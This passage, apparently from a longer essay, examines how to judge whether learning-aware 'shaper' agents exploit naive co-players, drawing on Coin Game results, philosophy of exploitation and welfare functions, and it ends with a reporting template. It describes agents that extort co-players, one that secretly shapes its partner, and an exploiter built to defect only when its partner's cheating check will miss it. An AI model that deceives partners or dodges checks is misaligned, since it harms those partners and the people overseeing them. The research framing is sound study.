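This loss is unlikely to be noise. If the co-player's true average were 4.25, the same as the naive pair's, an average of −24.62 over 10 runs would be surprising unless the standard deviation between runs were around 45. That is more than the shaper's whole payoff. Shaping may not explain all of the loss, though, because Lu and colleagues included no control with an experienced naive partner.

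In slides about the paper, Lu and colleagues summarised the Coin Game result as "MFOS positively influences PPO". The paper gives some support for this, since the naive learner became more likely to pick up coins of its own colour, the cooperative way to play. Picking up one's own colour raises the total by 1 and taking the other player's coin lowers it by 1, so this change helps explain why the total rose. The change didn't protect the learner from a shaper that kept taking its coins.

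Khan and colleagues re-ran the Coin Game and reached a different verdict on M-FOS. They trained one version with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network and move toward those that score well. This version scored 3.13 a match and its co-player scored 2.27, compared with 0.47 and 0.26 for two naive learners. Both players gained, and the co-player got 43 per cent of the surplus. A second version, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, scored 0.94 and left its co-player with −0.23, so compared with the naive learners, the shaper gained about as much as the co-player lost.

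Khan and colleagues also changed what the players see, so the training algorithm isn't the only difference from the original experiment. They consider the game a poor test of shaping because a player can often infer past defections from the current positions. If both players and a coin are on one square, for example, the players have almost certainly just gone for the same coin. A shaper without memory did about as well in the Coin Game as one with memory, so the game is weak evidence about situations where a shaper has to remember how its co-player behaved.

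## Deciding which comparison should govern the word exploitative

When a shaper gets 3.4 and its co-player gets 1.8, the co-player gets more than its security payoff and more than it would in a pair of naive learners, but much less than it would under mutual cooperation. These comparisons measure different things, so more calculation won't resolve the conflict between them. The judge has to decide which comparison people mean when they call a shaper exploitative. Philosophers have argued about the same problem in prices, wages and rescues, where a deal can leave both sides better off and still seem wrong.

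### A fair price

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone, in the moral sense, as taking unfair advantage of them, which doesn't always make them worse off. Suppose a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than if he had never appeared, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price. In his book *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that a deal like this can be exploitative even though the buyer agreed to it and gained from it.

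Treating an equal division of the gain as the fair price gives an absurd result here. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 per cent of the gain and the seller gets 0.1 per cent, so by this standard she is exploiting him. Judging influence only by the shaper's share of the surplus leads to the same problem whenever the co-player has much more at stake than the shaper.

Wertheimer's standard is the price the goods would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's ignorance or desperation. He claimed only that this price may well be non-exploitative, not that it is just in every respect.

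In the donation game, the players trade cooperation. Every player can supply it and wants it, so if they could choose their partners and knew how each would behave, one cooperative move should trade for another. The extortioner in the opening example returns only six cooperative moves for every ten it receives. On equal terms both players would get 3, so the co-player gets 1.2 less than it would on equal terms, even though it gains from the deal.

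A defender of the shaper could object that having more information isn't always an unfair advantage. Universities charge for what they know, and the shaper's developer may have paid a lot to learn how naive learners behave. Taking advantage of pressure isn't always unfair either, since someone who forgot their lunch may pay more for a sandwich without being wronged. Wertheimer's market excludes both advantages, and his critics doubt that it should.

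The hypothetical price also depends on which side is scarce. If many shapers competed for a few co-players, they would keep improving their offers until the co-players got nearly 3.67. If co-players were plentiful and shapers scarce, the co-players would have to accept little more than 1. Trading one move for one is reasonable only because the two players are in the same position.

John Locke used a simpler standard, the going rate where the sale happens. If anchors usually cost £100, he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. Judges can sometimes apply this standard directly to shapers. The shapers that Meulemans and colleagues trained in a mixed group cooperate with one another and extort naive learners, so the naive learners get worse terms than the going rate. Locke's standard doesn't help where everyone extorts, because the going rate is then extortionate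 too.

### Threats and offers

The word "extortion" suggests a threat, and Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) gives a test for threats. As the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises his view, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of some action worse than they would have been in the normal course of events, and an offer if it makes them better.

The extortioner's policy amounts to a proposal that the co-player gets 1 if it always defects and 1.8 if it always cooperates. Whether this proposal is a threat depends on the kind of partner the co-player could normally have expected.

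| Expected partner | Co-player gets by defecting | Co-player gets by cooperating | The extortioner's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 0 | An offer |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 3 | A poorer offer than usual |
| Returns cooperation and forgives half of all defections | 2.5 | 3 | A threat |

The extortioner threatens the co-player only in the last case, where defecting would normally have earned 2.5 and now earns 1. But tit-for-tat also reduces the payoff from defecting to 1, so by this standard it is also a threat. The two strategies punish defection equally and differ in how much they reward cooperation. Nozick's test therefore can't show what is wrong with the extortioner's terms.

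It works better in Chicken. If the other driver would normally swerve, a co-player that goes straight gets 3. A shaper that always goes straight reduces that payoff to −5, which is a threat. If the other driver would have gone straight anyway, the co-player already faced −5, so the shaper has threatened nothing.

Nozick recognised that what normally happens can differ from what morally ought to happen. Suppose an owner who beats a slave every day promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten, so he calls it a threat. A co-player would always prefer a forgiving partner, so whether a shaper counts as exploitative depends on whether the co-player could morally expect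 forgiveness.

Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is an unstable standard. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt suggested a "subtraction baseline", which leaves out the person making the proposal, much as a judge can remove the shaper from the game. In the donation game, removing the shaper leaves the co-player with a payoff of 1, so extortion counts as an offer.

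### Leaving with a share

The economist John Roemer defined exploitation in 1982 by asking what would happen if a group left society. In a later restatement, Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, set three conditions for calling a group exploited:

1. The group would be better off if it left with an equal share per person of society's transferable productive assets, such as land and machines.
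2. Everyone else would be worse off if they left with their own equal share.
3. Everyone else would also be worse off if the group left with only what it owns now.

Changing the share in the first condition gives a different kind of exploitation. Roemer called it feudal exploitation if the group would gain by leaving with only its own possessions, as serfs would have gained by keeping their land and labour. He called it socialist exploitation if the group would gain by leaving with an equal share of everything, including skills.

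To apply this to shaping, suppose each naive learner in a population plays an extortioner, with the extortioner getting 3.4 and the learner 1.8. If the naive learners leave and play one another, the extortioners can play only among themselves, where they average at most 3, so they are worse off. Whether the naive learners would gain depends on what they take with them.

| What the naive learners take | What they would get | Verdict |
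|---|---|---|
| Only their present abilities | 1 | Not exploited |
| Equal access to shaping, and they learn to reciprocate | 3 | Exploited |
| Equal access to shaping, but they settle on defection | 1 | Not exploited |

Someone who thinks the shapers are entitled to their advantage will choose the first row. If they think every learner should have had the same ability, they will choose another row, and the verdict will depend on how well shapers do when they play one another. Roemer's distinction between skills and transferable assets is also hard to draw here because, although a person can't hand over a talent, a developer can copy a training method.

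Roemer gives an example like the opening one. Andrea has a big machine and Bob has a small one, with which he could produce enough to live on. Andrea hires Bob to work her machine, at a wage that lets him earn the same living with less labour, and she lives off the profits. Bob chooses the job and is better off for it. Roemer considers Bob exploited, but only because he assumes the unequal distribution of machines was unjust.

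Exploitation may not require an unjust starting point. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski imagines a woman stranded in the desert by her own poor planning, whose rescuer demands everything she owns. Nobody wronged her beforehand, but the terms are unfair. A co-player whose owner chose a cheap learning rule is in a similar position. Roemer's account gives a judge reason to object to extorting it only if the difference in ability was unjust, while Wertheimer's gives a reason either way.

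### If the shaper could have stayed away

The strongest defence of the extortioner is that it didn't have to play. Philosophers call this the non-worseness claim. If a person has a right not to deal with someone, then dealing with them can't be morally worse than not dealing, as long as both sides gain and consent and nobody else loses.

The standard example is a seller who takes generators to a disaster area and charges inflated prices. Nobody would have blamed him for staying at home, and his customers are better off because he came. The extortioner can make the same argument, since the co-player would have got 1 instead of 1.8 if the extortioner had stayed away.

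According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on exploitation, including Wertheimer, doubt the claim. One reply is that its conditions often don't hold. A naive learner that moves toward a higher payoff hasn't consented to anything, so consent would have to come from its owner. In the Coin Game, a player alone on the grid would collect coins and lose no points, so the co-player that ended with −24.62 would have been better off without the shaper. When a shaper teaches a co-player to share a monopoly, both firms gain, but their customers lose.

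Another reply accepts that dealing on unfair terms is no worse than doing nothing, but concludes that doing nothing may be worse than we thought. This is plausible for a party with a duty to help, such as a public agency that runs a service for small traders. It is less plausible for a private trading program, which can usually choose its partners.

A more general reply is that some duties begin only when people deal with each other. A firm doesn't have to hire anyone, but if it hires men and women for the same job, it should pay them equally, even if the women would rather have low pay than no job. The extortioner has at least three options. It and its co-player get 1 and 1 if it stays away, 3.4 and 1.8 if it extorts, and 3 and 3 if it reciprocates. The non-worseness claim compares extortion only with staying away. But the extortioner did play, and reciprocating would have lowered its payoff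 by 0.4 and raised the co-player's by 1.2.

This reply has the awkward consequence that a shaper who refuses to reciprocate seems to be at fault for extorting the co-player but not for staying away, although the co-player would prefer to be extorted. That is a good reason to separate the question of whether the shaper did wrong from the question of whether anyone should stop the extortion.

Suppose a marketplace bans extortion. The co-player then gets 3 if the shaper reciprocates and 1 if it leaves. The ban helps the co-player on average only if the chance of reciprocation is above 40 per cent, since 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is the co-player's payoff under extortion. A self-interested shaper with nowhere else to go would reciprocate, because it would get 3 instead of 1. If it can extort somebody elsewhere for 3.4, it will probably leave. Whoever runs the marketplace could instead make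 co-players less vulnerable, for example by giving them a better learning rule.

### How researchers on learning agents choose

Researchers who study shaping often change the baseline without saying so. When Meulemans and colleagues observe that a learning-aware agent often improves results for everyone, they are comparing with mutual defection among naive learners. When they write that such agents force naive learners into "unfair cooperation", they are implicitly comparing with an equal exchange. They also use the heading "Exploitation of naive agents" for the CleanUp-lite results, in which the naive learners did better than with other trained partners. These statements are compatible, but quoting only one of them gives the wrong impression.

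The Cooperative AI Foundation regards extortion as prosocial but inequitable. It argues that when a strong shaper meets weaker learners, "equitable cooperation has to be ensured exogenously", meaning by whoever sets the goals or the rules. It favours the average payoff of all players as the goal.

In the donation game, a shaper that maximizes the players' average payoff aims for 3 each. But maximizing the average is the same as maximizing total welfare, so the result is equal only when the largest total is equally divided. Other games need a different goal or an argument for accepting the inequality.

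Clifton and Riché, in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), suggest that the people who deploy the agents, whom they call principals, settle this beforehand. The principals agree on a welfare function, which scores each possible pair of payoffs, and each deploys an agent that learns to maximise the score and punishes a partner that doesn't. Clifton and Riché compare this to a contract with a means of enforcement. They regard the choice of function as an ethical judgement for the principals, so they don't argue for a particular one.

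A lopsided version of the donation game shows how much the verdict depends on which comparison we use. Each player starts with 1. The shaper's cooperation still lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 3, but the co-player's cooperation lowers its own payoff by 4 and raises the shaper's by 8. If they fail to agree, both defect and each gets 1.

| Welfare function | What it maximises | Shaper | Co-player |
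|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the payoffs | 8 | 0 |
| Nash | The product of the gains over disagreement | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of the two gains | 2.67 | 2.67 |

An outcome of 3.5 and 2.25 is right under the Nash function, leaves the co-player 0.42 short under the egalitarian function, and gives the co-player much too much under the utilitarian function. The principals would still disagree about which outcomes are exploitative unless they chose one function together.

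In this game, Clifton and Riché's enforcement method cannot sustain the utilitarian outcome. The method requires each player to prefer the agreed outcome to the punishment, but the co-player gets 0 under the utilitarian outcome and can get at least 1 by defecting in every round, whatever the punishment.

Principals also have a reason to misstate their payoffs, as Clifton and Riché acknowledge. Suppose the principals adopt the Nash function and the co-player's principal claims that each cooperative move lowers the co-player's payoff by 6 instead of 4. Under the function, the co-player then has to cooperate less often, so its true payoff is 2.75 and the shaper's is 2.5. The co-player's principal has gained 0.5 and the shaper has lost 1, although the agents seem to have followed the agreement perfectly.

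Once the principals have an agreement, exploitation can mean profiting from breaking it. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. When two of their agents played each other, each averaged −1.11 over 4,000 rounds. They then built an exploiter that predicts when its partner's test for cheating will miss a defection, and defects only then. Against it, their agent averaged −1.41 and the exploiter −0.98.

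Both players did much better than with mutual defection. But the agent scored 0.30 less than it did against an honest partner, a large gap relative to standard errors of at most 0.1. The loss was temporary, since by the end of play both players were cooperating and averaging within 0.03 of −1. The agreement set the baseline, so the judge only had to choose which period to evaluate.

Most real shapers and co-players will have no such agreement. The judge can then only ask what their principals would have accepted, and each principal would favour the function that suits its own agent.

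### Whether means matter

Payoffs alone can make an innocent party look like an exploiter. Jon Elster, criticising Roemer, imagined two groups with equal assets that never trade. One works hard only because its religion encourages it to look down on the other. The other is lazy because it wrongly blames the first group's grim way of life on long hours. The lazy group would be better off without the hard workers' example, and the hard workers would be worse off without somebody to look down on. Roemer's first two conditions therefore classify the hard workers as exploiters, although they have taken nothing from anybody.

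Something similar can happen between learners, since any agent's behaviour affects what its partners learn. Roemer added a condition that the exploiting group must dominate the other, but admitted he had no clear account of domination.

Benjamin Ferguson has proposed adding a belief condition, so that one person exploits another if the first gains unfairly and believes, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the second. He wants this condition because slightly unfair deals are very common, and often nobody knows who got the better of them. The experiment in which Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation is similar, because without the bonus the shaper came out only slightly ahead. If a difference that small counts as exploitation, almost every episode will count.

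A shaper that is only a trained policy may have no beliefs about wrongdoing, so the condition has to apply to the people who built or deployed it. The judge needs to know whether they trained it against naive learners, whether they saw it withdraw its cooperation once a learner was cooperating, and whether they told anyone. Not having looked at how the co-players fared doesn't always excuse a developer, who could still have known better.

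The essay *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* makes a related distinction between accounts that explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes from a baseline and accounts that focus on the coercer. A payoff record contains evidence only about the victim's situation. Evidence about the shaper must come from training logs, test results and messages between the people involved.

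It also matters whether the co-player's principal consented. Suppose she knew that the shaper returned only six cooperative moves in ten, and left her agent in the game because a payoff of 1.8 was better than 1. Her consent makes the arrangement more respectable than a secret one with the same payoffs, but on Wertheimer's account it doesn't make the terms fair.

A principal who can withdraw her agent can limit its losses. If she checks the payoffs every ten rounds and withdraws as soon as the average falls below 1, her agent can lose at most 10 units relative to never playing. An unmonitored learner's losses have no such limit. If the principal could easily have monitored her agent and didn't, she shares some responsibility for the loss. The shaper's gain may then be less objectionable, though there can still be limits on how much it may take from a careless partner.

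Covert influence can also produce a fair result. A shaper might secretly teach its co-player to reciprocate, so that both get 3. Someone could reasonably object to the secrecy, but the shaper's gain was fair, so "manipulative" is a better word than "exploitative". Judges should use the payoffs to decide whether the gain was unfair and the evidence about conduct to decide whom to blame.

### Matching the comparison to the purpose

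The best baseline for detecting harm is what the co-player would have got with an ordinary partner, usually measured in matched runs with a naive learner. The criterion is whether the co-player got less than that, and a payoff below the security payoff deserves a separate warning. This comparison finds damage that the shaping caused, which is what a safety test should detect. But nearly every extortioner passes this test in the prisoner's dilemma, so passing shouldn't count as evidence of fair treatment.

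The baseline for judging fairness should be fair terms, meaning the payoffs that equally capable agents in the players' positions could both accept. In the donation game, that is 3 each. This comparison should govern the word "exploitative", because to call someone exploitative is to accuse them of taking unfair advantage. Mutual defection is not a fair baseline, since the learners end up there by failing to cooperate and nobody chose it as a just division.

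The criterion should be whether the shaper took a larger share of the gain than fair terms would have given it. Comparing payoffs with 3 isn't enough. An extortioner whose co-player cooperates half the time gets 2.2 and leaves the co-player 1.4. Both payoffs are below 3, which could look like a shared failure, but the shaper has taken three quarters of the gain instead of half. By the same criterion, the seller's 0.1 per cent of the gain from selling the hiker water is too much, because a normal price would have given him far less.

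This comparison has two drawbacks. When the players' positions differ, people can reasonably disagree about fair terms, as the three welfare functions show, so the judge has to name the standard. Small departures from fair terms are also common, so the judge should decide in advance how large a departure has to be to count as exploitative. If the shaper's share means little, as when one player loses, the judge has to compare each player's payoff with fair terms directly.

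A regulator or marketplace choosing a rule for many agents needs to compare whole populations under different rules. Suppose half the agents are shapers and half are naive learners. They meet at random, and shapers always reciprocate with one another.

| Shapers' rule toward naive learners | Naive learner gets | Shaper gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Reciprocate | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

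Average welfare is the natural criterion because a principal who doesn't know which kind of agent she will have can expect the average. This criterion favours reciprocity here. But extortion widens the gap between shapers and naive learners from 1 to 1.8, which gives principals a stronger reason to replace their naive learners. If they all did, everyone would get 3 under either rule. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly argues that a world full of M-FOS agents would be maximally prosocial.

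The regulator would have to weigh that possible benefit against the losses along the way and the cost of more sophisticated learners. Averages can also hide people who lose. In the lopsided game, a principal with an even chance of being on either side would expect 4 from the utilitarian function and 2.875 from the Nash function, but the utilitarian outcome leaves one side with 0. A rule for many agents should therefore include a minimum payoff, and the security payoff is the easiest minimum to defend.

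### What to report

A short report can cover all this in six entries. The table fills them in for the opening example.

| Entry | Opening example |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | Shaper 3.4 and co-player 1.8 per round, in the game's own payoffs |
| Period | After the payoffs had settled, with no figures for the learning period |
| Baselines | Naive pair, 1 each; security payoff, 1; fair terms, 3 each, from trading one cooperative move for one |
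| Criteria | Both gained over the naive pair; total rose from 2 to 5.2; shaper took 75 per cent of the gain, against 50 per cent on fair terms |
| Sensitivity | The co-player's gain of 0.8 becomes a loss of about 1.2 if it would otherwise have learned among reciprocators |
| Sentence | "After learning, both agents did better than two naive learners would have, but the shaper took three quarters of the gain when equal terms would have given it half." |

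The judge can add that the shaping was exploitative by the standard of equal terms. Saying that the shaping benefited both agents is true of the settled payoffs only if the co-player would otherwise have had a naive partner, and it leaves out the unequal terms. To say that the shaper harmed its co-player, the judge needs evidence that the co-player would otherwise have had a better partner.

For experimental results, the sensitivity entry should also give the margin of error. If that margin extends to both sides of a baseline, the sentence shouldn't claim a gain or a loss. When Cooijmans and colleagues re-ran M-FOS, the co-player's average was within one standard error of its security payoff, which supports a sentence such as "the co-player did about as well as its security payoff". Evidence about what the principals knew belongs in a separate sentence, so that readers who disagree about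 how much the means matter can still use the payoffs.
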